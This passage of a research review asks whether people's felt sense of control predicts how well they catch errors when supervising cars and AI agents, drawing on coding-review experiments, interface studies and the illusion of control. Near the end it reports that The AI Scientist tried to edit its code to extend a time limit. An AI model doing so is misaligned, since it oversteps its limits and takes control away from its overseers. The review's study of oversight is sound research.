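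In three of the four conditions, a warning alerted drivers to the problem. Only drivers without a warning had to notice for themselves that the car could not cope, and they failed to avoid a collision in almost a third of drives. They also had an advantage over drivers on real roads, because every drive ended in an emergency and after the first few they could have expected one. On a motorway, hours or months might pass between failures.

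With or without the warning, the car drove itself in the same way, and the person watched the same road with the same ability to take over. If drivers felt equally in control in both conditions, their ratings of control could not have explained why collisions doubled without the warning. The warning might also have made drivers feel more in control, but it would still have reduced collisions mainly by telling them when to act. Feeling in control could matter more within the no-warning condition, where some drivers reacted in time and others did not.

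### Which studies tested the prediction

In the table, "unclear" means the abstract doesn't give enough information to tell. The detection column shows whether the researchers measured how well people noticed that the system was failing, rather than how well they drove or how quickly they made a decision.

| Study | Felt agency measured | System errors or failures included | Detection measured | Felt agency tested as a mediator |
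|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endsley and Kiris | No | Yes | No, decision time after a failure | No |
| Onnasch and colleagues | No | Yes | Only as part of performance during failures | No |
| Berberian and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No |
| Le Goff and colleagues | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Vantrepotte and colleagues | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control and acceptability* | Yes | Reliability examined | Unclear | Unclear |
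| Wen and colleagues, braking help | Yes | No | No | No |
| Yun and colleagues, brain activity | Yes | No | No | No |
| *Examining Drivers' Sense of Agency When Operating Level 3 Automated Vehicles* | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Gallouin and colleagues | No | Yes | Indirectly, through reactions and collisions without a warning | No |

Researchers could fill much of this gap by adding a control rating to the takeover experiment. At an unpredictable moment before the emergency, drivers without a warning would rate how much in control they felt. Some drives would need to end without an emergency, so that researchers could count unnecessary takeovers as well as missed dangers, and some would need to omit the rating. With 40 drivers, the experiment could reliably detect a correlation across drivers only if it were about 0.43 or stronger. Comparing each driver with herself would require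 many more than four drives per person.

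## Evidence from checking the work of AI agents

People who check an AI agent's code are easier to study than people who supervise a car, because an experimenter can plant a defect and see whether it is still there when the programmer hands over the work. Dissanayake and colleagues did this with 36 programmers in an October 2026 experiment. They recorded in detail where people's checking failed, but did not measure how in control the programmers felt.

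After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the finished code met every requirement, and how thoroughly they had checked the agent's suggestions. Neither question was about who caused or controlled the result, so the correlations in this experiment can't be treated as correlations with felt agency. The record of how people missed defects is still relevant because it doesn't depend on what they felt. The thoroughness rating is also a useful comparison because, like an agency rating, it is people's own report of their part in the work.

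Each participant completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent that edited the file directly. Participants had to run automatic checks before handing over their work, and the experimenters had told them that these checks covered only basic functionality. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In two others, it contained a silent defect, which the checks did not detect. In the remaining two, the code failed the checks and a comment explained the problem. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent.

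One task was to turn a list of charges and refunds into a total for each member. The agent's faulty version ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again might not reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

Participants repaired the silent defect in 28 of the 71 tasks that had one, or 39%. The 71 tasks exclude one with no usable outcome.

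### Confidence after a missed error

In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained (79%), participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. A company could not safely rely on these ratings. But participants were also confident when they had succeeded, so the figure doesn't show on its own that confidence is useless as a predictor. In the first round of three tasks, average confidence was 4.30 when participants repaired the silent defect and 4.12 when they missed it. In the second round, it was 4.22 and 3.94. Confidence was therefore slightly higher after success in both rounds, but Dissanayake and colleagues found that it did not reliably separate success from failure. Almost everyone used the top of the scale, which leaves little room for a correlation. Agency ratings clustered near the bottom of a scale would create the same problem.

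Confidence also varied little even when performance varied a lot. Between the two rounds, participants saw how their first three solutions had done. They repaired 51% of silent defects in the second round, up from 28% in the first, while their average confidence on those tasks went from 4.17 to 4.09. The repair rate ranged from 8% on the hardest of the six tasks to 75% on the easiest, but average confidence ranged only from 3.83 to 4.50.

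In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) found similarly flat confidence in a task that involved no repairs. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a stated condition does not hold, so programmers can use it to test what a function returns. The researchers showed 86 Python programmers up to ten functions apiece, each with an assertion that GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 had written, and asked whether the assertion described the function correctly.

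Participants accepted 73.9% of the correct assertions but rejected only 49.0% of the incorrect ones. Their average confidence stayed between 3.98 and 4.14 on a scale from 0 to 5, regardless of whether the assertion was correct or whether they had judged it correctly.

A score of 49% looks like guessing, but participants rejected only 26.1% of the correct assertions, so they could tell the two kinds apart to some extent. Treating a rejected incorrect assertion as a hit gives

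d′ = z(0.490) − z(0.261) ≈ −0.03 + 0.64 = 0.61

c = −½(−0.03 − 0.64) ≈ 0.33

These values are rough because they pool all the participants, but they suggest that people were weak at recognising faults and also inclined to accept what they saw. Someone equally sensitive but with no bias either way would have judged about 62% of each kind correctly. Kaufman and colleagues likewise suggest that programmers may be biased towards accepting AI-generated assertions, but add that it may simply be harder to show that a logical statement is wrong than to confirm that it is right.

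### Thoroughness and time

Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness predicted whether they repaired a defect better than their confidence did. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants rated their thoroughness 4.14 on average when they repaired a silent defect and 3.49 when they missed it (r = 0.27, or about 7% of the variance). Someone trying to tell a task with a repaired defect from one with a missed defect would be right about two times in three by choosing the task with the higher rating.

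This is too weak a basis for deciding whether a particular piece of code is safe to release. Participants also gave the rating after they had found or missed the defect, so it may partly reflect their success instead of predicting it.

The rating was more informative when compared with the same person's other ratings. Participants rated themselves as more thorough on tasks where they spent longer (r = 0.26) or ran the code more often (r = 0.16) than usual. Sixteen people repaired one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they repaired the defect. Ten rated that task higher, four rated both the same and one rated it lower, which accounts for only 15 of the 16.

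People who generally rated themselves high did not detectably check more than people who rated themselves low. The experiment had 36 participants, so it could easily have missed a between-person correlation below about 0.45. Still, on this evidence, a manager has more reason to compare a reviewer's rating with that reviewer's usual rating than with a colleague's. We don't know whether the same is true of felt agency.

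The direction of the eye-tracking result depended on the comparison. Across all silent-defect tasks, participants made fewer fixations (pauses of the eyes on one point) per minute when they repaired the defect than when they missed it (147 against 167). But the 16 people with one success and one failure made about seven more fixations per minute on the task where they succeeded. An alarm based on the pooled data would have been set to detect the wrong change in these people. The within-person difference also became uncertain once the researchers adjusted for time and task order. Measures of heart activity and breathing did not distinguish repaired defects from missed ones.

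Time on task was a much stronger sign of success. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they repaired the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. In a model that adjusted for round and task order, more time was associated with much higher odds of a repair (odds ratio 5.32, 95% credible interval 2.50 to 11.35). Participants also spent 62% of their time not typing when they succeeded, compared with 43% when they failed, and may have been reading or thinking during that time. Software that measures attention by keystrokes could therefore misclassify careful reviewers as idle.

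People who found a defect also had to repair it and test the repair, which must account for some of the extra time. The study of assertions involved no repairs, yet participants took 123 seconds on average when they correctly rejected an incorrect assertion and 97 seconds when they wrongly accepted one. For correct assertions, they took about as long whether they answered rightly or wrongly. Recognising an error seems to take longer than overlooking it, although this doesn't show that making everyone spend longer would help.

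### From checking to repair

Most participants who missed a silent defect had tried to check the code. Dissanayake and colleagues combined participants' messages to the agent with records of their tests and edits, and worked out how far each attempt got:

| What participants did | Tasks | Defects missed at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Received code with a silent defect | 71 | |
| Did more than run the required checks | 65 | 6 |
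| Examined a risk connected with the task's requirements | 40 | 23 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 | 5 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 | 5 |
| Repaired it | 26 | 4 |

Participants repaired two more defects without a targeted test, bringing the total to 28. They repaired at least one of the two by reading the code.

More than half of the misses happened because people checked the wrong things. In 23 tasks, they ran the supplied example again or asked the agent to check its work without saying what to look for. One participant reported assuming the code was correct because the test cases and required checks had passed. Mitchell and colleagues describe the same shortcut among experienced developers who oversee coding agents. Another participant noticed that the supplied example didn't test whether the program treated uppercase and lowercase letters alike, tested this,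 and found the defect.

Participants already did some extra checking in 65 of the 71 tasks, leaving little room for a feeling of control to improve oversight just by making people more willing to check. If they had also checked in the other six, with the same success rate, they would have repaired two or three more defects (6 × 28/65 ≈ 2.6). A feeling of control could help more if it led people to think harder about what might be wrong, but they would still need to know enough to choose a test that would reveal the defect.

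More skilled programmers repaired more of the silent defects in this experiment. Beginners repaired 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Repair rates showed no such relation to experience with AI agents. Less experienced programmers were not correspondingly less confident, so their lack of skill could not be inferred from their confidence. Kaufman and colleagues, with a larger sample, found no evidence that programming experience predicted how well people judged assertions. Repairing a program may depend more on experience than judging a single line does, or the difference between the two results may be due to chance.

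The improvement in the second round also seems to have come from better checks. Participants did extra checking about as often as before (in 91% of tasks, compared with 92% in the first round), but they examined a relevant risk in 63% of tasks, up from 50%, and recognised the defect in 54%, up from 31%. Only the increase in recognition was statistically significant after the researchers allowed for differences between tasks. One participant reported suspecting a trap and checking more carefully after failing a task in the first round.

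The results do not include how often participants needlessly changed the agent's correct code, so it is unclear whether greater suspicion also led people to reject correct work. However, objecting to everything would not have helped participants much, because they had to repair the code to succeed.

### After a visible failure

Obvious errors might make people more careful with the next piece of work. Participants repaired a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came right after a task whose code had visibly failed the checks, but in only 1 of 11 when they had completed a correct task in between. In interviews before the experiment, one person said a made-up citation had "snapped me out of it".

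The result is tentative. Overall, participants repaired about the same share of silent defects before seeing a visible failure in that round (39%) as after seeing one (40%). Only six people were in the group with a correct task in between, and some tasks were much harder than others, although the difference remained when the researchers adjusted for difficulty. The two groups' repairs, 12 and 1, also add up to 13 out of 35, whereas the 40% figure implies 14. If the missing repair belonged to the smaller group, that group's success rate would double to 18%, and the difference between the groups would no longer be significant in a simple test (p ≈ 0.14).

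If the effect is real, a supervisor's alertness can fade after a single success.

### Faster checking and higher confidence

An interface can make people more confident in their review without making them better at finding errors. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied people who checked the answers of an agent that searches the web. One question given to the agent was how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. The agent had to find the prices, choose which applied and calculate the saving, so it could go wrong at several steps.

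The researchers first tried three kinds of summary with 12 people. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written summary linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The questions differed between the summaries, so the comparison is only suggestive. When participants accepted wrong answers, they often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, and one added that they could have followed a similar process.

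This remark comes close to describing felt agency. People who recognise an agent's plan as one they would have chosen might both feel that the work is partly their own and fail to look for mistakes in how the agent carried it out. The study did not measure this, but it would be worth testing.

The researchers then built a new view that combined the list with links to the agent's steps, and compared it with the standard log. Twelve other people each judged four answers with each view, two of them right and two wrong. They rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The counts of wrong and right answers below follow from the reported averages:

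| | Standard view | New view |
|---|---|---|
| All answers judged correctly, out of 48 | 35 (73%) | 37 (77%) |
| Wrong answers recognised, out of 24 | 13 | 13 |
| Right answers rejected, out of 24 | 2 | 0 |
| Average time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after recognising a wrong answer | 3.54 | 4.23 |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |

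Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report that the new view had no meaningful effect on accuracy. Participants recognised the same number of wrong answers with either view, and the small gain in accuracy came from two fewer false alarms. With the new view, they found errors faster and were more confident, especially when they had missed an error. Their average confidence with the new view was higher for wrong answers they accepted than for those they caught.

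The study was too small to give precise estimates. The gain in speed was 0.65 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from a gain of 1.54 to a loss of 0.12. The rise in confidence after a missed error was 0.85 standard deviations (0.01 to 1.88). Each person contributed several judgements to these comparisons, so the intervals are probably too narrow.

The new view put a green tick next to each requirement the agent claimed to have met, even if the claim was false. The researchers think the ticks may have contributed to the extra confidence. Similarly, Kaufman and colleagues found that adding explanatory comments to assertions did not improve accuracy overall. A comment that left out one of the assertion's conditions raised average confidence from 3.99 (with no comment) to 4.25, but accuracy was lower than with a complete comment (odds ratio 0.58). In both experiments, people who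 were given more to read were more confident but did not catch more errors.

### Studies that asked about control

Three searches of the preprint server arXiv for studies of AI-assisted writing, coding and decisions from 2025 onwards found none that reports how people's ratings of control relate to the errors they catch. The searches did not cover PubMed or the wider web, so such a study may exist elsewhere.

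Two experiments come fairly close to testing this question. *ParallelPilot* (2026) had 16 developers supervise several coding agents at once, for 20 minutes with a dashboard that flagged agents needing attention and for 20 minutes without it. They finished an average of 5.69 of the six tasks with the dashboard and 4.19 without. They also reported being more aware of when to step in, but neither their perceived control nor the success of their interventions improved. This suggests that people can feel more aware without feeling more in control, although with so few participants the experiment could have missed a moderate gain in control. Awareness was self-rated, and the experimenters did not require anyone to review the code, so participants could have noticed every request from an agent and still overlooked a silent defect.

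*Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) found that people felt more in control of an AI agent when they used an interface called TaskVM, which lists what the user wants changed, what must stay the same and what the screen currently shows. If an agent has to postpone a meeting, for example, the user can specify that it must not touch a flight booking. In the study, 37 people compared TaskVM with a chat interface, and the researchers replayed the agent's work so that its results were the same in both. With TaskVM, participants trusted the agent more and felt more able to recover from problems. Their perceived control increased most for stopping and redirecting the agent.

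Those higher ratings may have been accurate. In separate automated tests, TaskVM restored the earlier state in four of the six trials that called for it, while two conventional agents did so in none of eight. But the researchers held the results constant in the user study, so it cannot show that people who felt more in control prevented more harm.

Other studies found that users' feeling of control depended little on what they did. *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (2026) tested a mode in which a spreadsheet agent presents a plan that the user can change. Participants said the controls gave them a sense of control, but they almost never used them, and the results were similar to those without a plan. The paper cites a similar finding by Kazemitabaar and colleagues, whose participants felt more in control with tools for steering an AI but performed no better. Having the option to intervene may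 be enough to make people feel in control, but it doesn't correct errors unless they use it.

*The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025) found that when a robot did more of the work, its 24 users performed better but felt less agency. Performance meant completing a physical task, so the result isn't direct evidence about how well people notice a robot's mistakes.

*Verification Without Distrust* (2026) examined how much people feel in control of everyday chatbots and how they oversee them. Users' satisfaction with the chatbots was 0.72 standard deviations higher than their feeling of control, and neither trust nor oversight behaviour explained much of this gap. The result counts against the view that feeling in control is the same as feeling comfortable, since people can be satisfied without feeling in control. It also offers little support for the idea that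 feeling in control predicts better oversight. If people felt in control because they checked and corrected the chatbot, their oversight behaviour should have explained more of the gap. However, as the programmers with silent defects showed, people who check more often don't necessarily catch more errors.

Research on AI-assisted writing has so far measured feelings of control and error detection in separate studies. *Understanding and Supporting Formal Email Exchange by Answering AI-Generated Questions* (2025) found that people felt less agency and control when they replied to emails by answering an AI's questions than when they wrote a prompt or worked without AI. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) planted errors in three of five writing projects and recorded how often participants accepted the faulty drafts. Participants generally judged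 these projects less accurately than the error-free ones, a weakness that also appeared with assertions. However, the experiment was designed to measure trust, overreliance and perceived critical thinking, not feelings of control.

How people feel about their own role may also affect how they respond to errors they notice, but the evidence is mixed. In *MeetMap* (2025), where an AI helped people make a visual map of a meeting, those who felt more ownership of the map were less tolerant of mistakes. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) found that people who felt AI had increased their agency kept using it much as before, even after serious errors. One woman had to make a presentation herself after a chatbot failed to produce it as promised, but she did not consider giving up the chatbot.

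These two studies asked about different feelings. The first was about ownership of a particular piece of work, and the second was about how much more people felt they could do in their lives with AI. A programmer might have both feelings at once. She might reject a faulty repair because it will carry her name, then give the same agent its next task without checking its work more closely.

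## Felt agency as a design goal for oversight

Several researchers want designers to strengthen supervisors' felt agency, although experiments have not yet shown that this helps people catch errors. They would use the feeling to compare interfaces, decide what an AI system should explain, or judge whether people have meaningful control over a machine. If they are right, a company could improve oversight by designing for something it can measure in seconds, but if they are wrong, its supervisors may feel more in control and still miss as many errors as before.

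### Four proposals

Researchers usually attribute the out-of-the-loop problem to fading vigilance, too much trust or a poor grasp of the situation. In *Sense of Control in Supervision Tasks of Automated Systems*, Berberian, Le Blaye and colleagues (2012), the ONERA group behind the aircraft experiment, argue that these explanations obscure the more basic question of what distinguishes a supervisor who is in control from a complacent one. They assume that pilots lose track of what an automated aircraft is doing because they no longer feel that they are causing its actions. The reverse is at least as plausible, since pilots who have lost track of the aircraft have good reason to feel less in control.

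Berberian and colleagues proposed using intentional binding to evaluate interfaces. To strengthen a supervisor's feeling of control, they drew on the psychologist Daniel Wegner, who thought that people feel they caused an event if they thought of it just beforehand, it matches the thought, and they see no other likely cause. They believed designers could use these principles to "artificially modulate" the feeling. Some of this would be harmless. For example, an autopilot could prompt the pilot to choose a goal just before it acts, then carry out her choice. But the easiest way to make other causes seem unlikely is to hide what the machine did, which a supervisor needs to see.

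People can also feel that they caused something that never happened. In an experiment that the ONERA group describes, participants came across the word "deer" in one task, then typed random letters for five minutes without seeing the screen. When they rated how far they had authored various words, they rated "deer" higher than the others, although they had typed none of them.

The group's own early test was more encouraging. Participants guided a partly automated robot past obstacles in a video game, with 30%, 50% or 70% of the authority over its movements. Their feeling of control depended on both how much authority they had and how well they did. Information about what the robot was going to do didn't affect that feeling.

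In *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian extend the argument to AI and nevertheless give such information a central place. They think an AI system can restore its user's felt agency by sharing its intentions, as people do when they work together, and they distinguish three levels of intention. For the agent repairing the billing system, the distal intention is to stop duplicate charges, the proximal intention is to look for an earlier payment before sending a new one, and the motor intentions correspond roughly to the individual edits. They cite the experiments by Le Goff and colleagues, where an autopilot displayed the word "AVOID" and its chosen direction, as evidence that sharing intentions above the motor level strengthens felt agency.

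This advice may be sound even if it doesn't increase felt agency. A programmer who knows that the agent is supposed to look for an earlier payment can check whether the code does so. Pagliari and colleagues also say that explanations should not lead operators to accept a system's proposals without discussion, and that explanations in recommendation systems can make the recommended items more persuasive. A company that measured only felt agency and acceptance would not notice if its explanations persuaded operators without helping them judge the system's proposals.

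Tiebosch's (2024) master's thesis at Radboud University, *Empirical Foundations for Meaningful Human Control*, uses felt agency to support Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's philosophical account of control. The account requires that a system respond to the relevant human reasons (the tracking condition) and that someone understand the system and be able to bear moral responsibility for what it does (the tracing condition). A system that meets both conditions may ignore a command that conflicts with the person's larger aim. Tiebosch finds support for this in the delayed-dot experiment, where participants felt more in control when the computer discarded turns away from the target. Tiebosch suggests using measures such as binding to evaluate meaningful control, and claims that designing a system for either felt agency or meaningful control automatically designs it for the other.

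However, the dot experiment does not show that the computer responded to anyone's reasons. The experimenters chose the target, and participants wanted to reach it because they were told to. If a participant had decided to go somewhere else, the computer would still have discarded many of her turns. She would presumably have felt much less in control, but the experiment never tested this. A high rating may therefore show only that the participant and the computer happened to have the same goal, whereas a supervisor most needs control when the machine's goal differs from her own.

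Felt agency cannot establish the tracing condition either, as one of the thesis's examples suggests. Mark, an operator with no medical training, asks a diagnostic system for a diagnosis and gets a wrong one. The system did what he asked, and he could have felt fully in control even though he had no way to judge the result.

Kong (2026), in *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency*, proposes measuring felt agency earlier, when people make a decision. Kong separates the feeling of having made a decision from the feelings of controlling one's movements and causing an outcome, and predicts that AI suggestions will weaken the feeling of having made the decision but leave measures of causing the outcome unchanged. This distinction would be useful for the programmer, who may rightly feel that she released a repair but also feel that the agent decided what the repair should be.

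Kong's proposal is conceptual and includes no data. It also combines originating a decision with committing to it, which are different for a reviewer. Someone who carefully checks and approves an agent's plan may have overseen it well without originating it. Asking about decisions also doesn't prevent false beliefs from affecting the answers. Kong cites an experiment in which people reported about as much agency over a sound when they believed a thought had triggered it as when they believed a movement had.

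### The case for designing for felt agency

Felt agency might be worth pursuing even if it doesn't help anyone recognise errors better, because a supervisor also has to use the system and stay involved. Pagliari and colleagues point out that people want to feel in charge of a system, and that effort spent on an intelligent driving aid is wasted if drivers switch it off.

A little control can make people much more willing to use an algorithm. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) rewarded people for accurate forecasts and let them choose between their own forecasts and those of an imperfect algorithm. People who could modify the algorithm's forecasts were considerably more likely to choose it, performed better as a result, and were more satisfied with the process. The experiments did not measure felt agency, but Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that participants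 wanted some control over the outcome.

Participants did better because the algorithm was better than they were on average. Oversight concerns cases where the algorithm is wrong, and people who accept its outputs more readily may not handle those cases any better. Still, someone who makes 20 errors in 100 cases by hand would make fewer errors by accepting every output of a system that makes 5. If she would otherwise refuse to use the system, making her feel more in control could prevent errors.

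Feeling in control may also keep people involved. Pagliari and colleagues cite evidence that people monitor events more closely when they control them, and remember things better when they felt agency over them. Memory could matter a great deal in long tasks with an AI agent, where a reviewer may notice a fault only by comparing a late step with an early one. But if people attend mainly to what they control, a supervisor may neglect the work the AI did alone, which is the work she has to check.

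A drop in ratings could also be a sign that a supervisor is withdrawing. If a reviewer's ratings fall from 6 out of 10 to 3 over a month, her manager should talk to her to find out why. The manager shouldn't take the drop as evidence that she has become careless, because the feeling of control can decline for good reasons as well as bad ones.

Some design changes would improve both felt control and oversight. For example, a button that reverses the agent's last step gives a reviewer more control, and she would probably feel more in control. But a button that does nothing might raise her rating of how in control she feels by just as much.

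### Raising the feeling without adding control

Nakashima and Kumada (2022), in *Task-irrelevant object response to action enhances the sense of agency*, used a brief flash to raise felt agency. In their first experiment, 24 volunteers watched a black circle slide across a screen and pressed a key to brake it near a goal. The key worked on 15 trials in each block of 105. On the other 90, the computer stopped the circle at a random place near the goal, whatever the participant did. The experimenters mixed the two kinds of trial together and had told participants that some were automatic. After each trial, participants rated from 0 to 10 how much they felt they had stopped the circle themselves.

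On half of the automatic trials, the circle briefly turned white. In one block it did so when participants pressed the key, and in the other at random. A second experiment, with 24 new volunteers, compared this flash with a white square that appeared above the circle. The average ratings on automatic trials were:

| What flashed, and when | Without the flash | With the flash |
|---|---|---|
| The circle, at the keypress (first experiment) | 5.82 | 6.08 |
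| The circle, at random (first experiment) | 5.91 | 5.54 |
| The circle, at the keypress (second experiment) | 5.07 | 5.51 |
| A separate square, at the keypress (second experiment) | 4.97 | 5.16 (not significant) |

Participants felt more in control of stopping the circle when it flashed at their keypress, even though the flash had no influence on where the circle stopped. Random flashes lowered their ratings, so brightness alone does not explain the effect.

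The flash raised ratings by less than half a point, but real control did not have a very large effect either. On trials where the key worked, ratings in the same blocks averaged 6.80 in the first experiment and 6.47 in the second. Losing all control over the stop therefore lowered ratings by only 1.0 and 1.4 points, and the flash restored between a quarter and a third of that loss. The comparison is rough because the key worked on few trials, and Nakashima and Kumada did not analyse them.

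The researchers also report that the flash helped most for people whose felt agency had dropped most under automation (r = 0.43, 48 people), which would make it attractive for supervisors who feel left out. But they calculated both the drop and the gain from the flash by subtracting the same number, a participant's average on automatic trials without a flash. If that average was low by chance, both the drop and the gain would look too large. Some correlation would therefore appear even if the flash helped everyone equally.

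In a third experiment, participants knew that they always controlled the brake. The flash made no difference, even when a half-second delay had lowered their ratings to about 4. Nakashima and Kumada suggest that people who know a machine may be in control consider whether it caused the result, and that a response to their own keypress makes them less likely to think it did. If this is right, decorative feedback would mislead people mainly when they share control with automation.

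The experiments included no errors for participants to catch. The researchers do not expect the flash to help people who only watch a system, and they warn that a false feeling of control could make people careless. They add that designers who create such a feeling may be deceiving users.

*The Illusion of Control* (Vaccaro, Huang and colleagues, 2018) found that people were more satisfied with a social media feed when it had controls, whether or not the controls worked. The controls in the forecasting experiments were real, but participants' preference for an adjustable algorithm depended little on how much they could adjust it. These studies measured satisfaction and choice, which are only proxies for felt agency, but they suggest that designers can make people more comfortable with settings that give them little or no control.

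People in the feed study often blamed themselves when the feed did not match their expectations, even when the controls worked at random. Tiebosch sees an advantage in the tendency of people with strong felt agency to take responsibility for outcomes. But if their control is illusory, they take responsibility for failures they could not have prevented. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) applies the term "moral crumple zones" to people in this position, who are better placed to absorb the blame for a failure than to prevent it.

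Passi and Singh studied oversight of AI agents in a computational biology laboratory. They quote OpenAI's 2025 announcement of an agent mode for ChatGPT, which told users "you're always in control" because the agent asks permission before consequential actions and users can interrupt it. In their view, being able to pause an agent is of little use to someone who cannot follow its work or recognise when to step in. A takeover button may well make a person feel in control, but Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, also warn against treating its availability as proof of effective control.

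### Choosing the design with the highest rating

A company can end up with an interface that only feels better even if nobody means to mislead its supervisors. Suppose it tests three screens for approving an agent's code, and each reviewer checks 20 faulty and 80 correct changes. The numbers are invented:

| Screen | Average agency rating, out of 100 | Faults caught, out of 20 | Correct changes rejected, out of 80 | d′ | Extra days to build |
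|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain: approve and reject buttons | 45 | 10 | 8 | 1.28 | 0 |
| Animated: instant confirmations, and style settings that do not affect the code | 65 | 10 | 8 | 1.28 | 2 |
| Testing: a list of affected payments, and a way to try any case | 55 | 14 | 8 | 1.81 | 30 |

If the company had compared only the plain and testing screens, it would have found that the screen with the higher rating also led to better detection, and it might have adopted the rating as its measure. Once a designer adds the animated screen, using that measure leads the company to pick the wrong one. Across all three screens, the correlation between average ratings and faults caught is zero.

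Cosmetic changes are also quicker to make. In the time it takes to build the testing screen, the company could try 15 animated ones. Suppose the animated screens have no effect on the rating on average, but their effects vary with a standard deviation of 10 points. The best of the 15 would raise the rating by about 17 points on average, more than the testing screen did.

The same thing happens, less dramatically, when the company tries each kind of change equally often. Let σ₁ be the spread in ratings between designs that comes from real control, and σ₂ the spread that comes from everything else. If the two are independent and roughly normally distributed, the share of a design's advantage that probably comes from real control is

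σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂²)

With σ₁ = 5 and σ₂ = 10, the share due to real control is 25/125, or one fifth. If a design scored 20 points above average, about 4 of those points would come from real control and 16 from other features. The rating is still somewhat informative, but designs that raise it mostly through other features are over-represented among the highest-rated designs. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it.

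Like adding animations, secretly correcting users' mistakes could be an easy way for a system to score well on felt agency, since people tend to credit themselves with the improvement. Software companies often test variants on their users and automatically keep whichever scores best, so they could end up with such a system without anyone choosing it.

### Matching the feeling to actual control

Defenders of felt agency can reply that supervisors should feel only as much control as they have. By that standard, the animated screen's high rating would count as a fault. The robot experiment gives this view some support, since participants' feelings depended partly on their real authority. Pagliari and colleagues are less strict, accepting that a feeling of control may be illusory and weighing the ethical problems against benefits such as keeping the operator engaged. But an operator who stays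 engaged because of an illusion may be paying attention to the wrong things.

Researchers have to measure felt control and actual control on comparable scales to match one to the other, but a rating has no natural unit. In the flash experiments, participants' ratings averaged 5 to 6 out of 10 on trials where they had no control over the stop. Those ratings look too high, but participants may have used the scale only to compare one trial with another.

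It would be better to ask reviewers a question whose answer can be checked. After each approval, a reviewer could say whether the finished code would have been different if she had refused. Researchers could then check her answer by returning the agent to that point, entering a refusal and letting it continue. They could do this with a software agent in a test environment, though not with a real aircraft.

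Suppose she makes 20 decisions and thinks 15 of them mattered, but the reruns show that only 6 did. The animated screen might raise her estimate to 17. A screen that grouped trivial permissions together might lower it to 7, but her agency rating would probably fall too. Researchers would have to compare her answers with the reruns decision by decision, because she could get the total right and still be wrong about which decisions mattered.

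Reruns have problems too, because agents do not always do the same thing twice. Researchers would need to repeat both the approval and the refusal several times. An agent may also find a way around a restriction. Passi and Singh describe tests of The AI Scientist, a research system from Sakana AI. When its experiments ran past a time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Anyone who had set that limit and felt in control of the running time would have been mistaken.

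Researchers can at least partly measure how well a supervisor's feeling of control matches her actual control, but a supervisor whose feeling is accurate can still miss errors. For example, a programmer with a working stop button may correctly believe that she can prevent any release but still overlook a duplicate charge. Knowing which decisions matter could help her decide where to look, but researchers would have to test this.

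Another approach is to rate the machine instead of the person's feeling of control. In *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, Chiou and Lee are developing criteria for a machine's responsivity, its ability to anticipate what a situation requires and respond usefully. The criteria include whether the machine reports in time that it lacks the resources for a task, and whether it can detect that a person has missed a signal. A flash at a keypress should not raise a machine's rating on such criteria. Chiou and Lee planned an experiment to test whether the criteria are valid but had no results to report. A person could also still be inattentive while supervising a responsive machine.

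### Checks before adopting the measure

A company that wants to use agency ratings could test them on its own reviewers first. Five checks would cover the main ways in which the ratings could mislead it:

| Check | What the company does | Result that counts against the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded errors | Plants faults among correct work, and counts both the faults caught and the correct work rejected | Ratings do not predict how well reviewers tell the two apart |
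| Early ratings | Asks for the rating before reviewers find a fault or learn how they did | The relation appears only in ratings given afterwards |
| Simpler predictors | Compares the rating with time on task and each reviewer's past record | The rating adds little to them |
| Cosmetic change | Adds feedback that should raise ratings but cannot help anyone find a fault | Ratings rise and detection does not |
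| Retest after redesign | Repeats the seeded test whenever the interface or the agent changes substantially | The earlier relation no longer holds |

Time on task is a hard predictor to improve on because software can record it without interrupting anyone, and it was strongly associated with repairing silent defects in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. Part of that time went into the repairs, so it is fairer to compare the rating with time spent before the reviewer first objects or approves. If that time and past record together identify the task with the missed fault in 75% of pairs, and adding the rating raises this to 76%, the company would have little reason to keep asking for the rating. It should make this comparison on new tasks, because an extra predictor almost always seems to help on the tasks used to fit the prediction.

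The most informative check could be the cosmetic change, in which the company adds a short animation after each approval for a random half of its reviewers. If ratings of control rise but fault detection stays the same, the company should not use the ratings to choose interfaces, though they might still help it notice a change in someone who keeps using the same screen. If detection rises too, that would be unusually good evidence that feeling in control itself helps, since the animation gives no information about faults.

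Showing that detection has stayed the same takes a lot of data. If reviewers catch about half of the faults, the company needs roughly 770 seeded faults for each version of the screen to estimate the difference to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. That is 39 reviewers per version with 20 faults each, and more if reviewers differ widely in skill. Finding no significant difference among ten reviewers would be very weak evidence that detection had stayed the same.

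Retesting matters because the company's designers may change how well felt control predicts error-catching, as the animated screen did in the invented example. They will change it faster if their bonuses depend on users' ratings of felt control.

### What the EU AI Act requires
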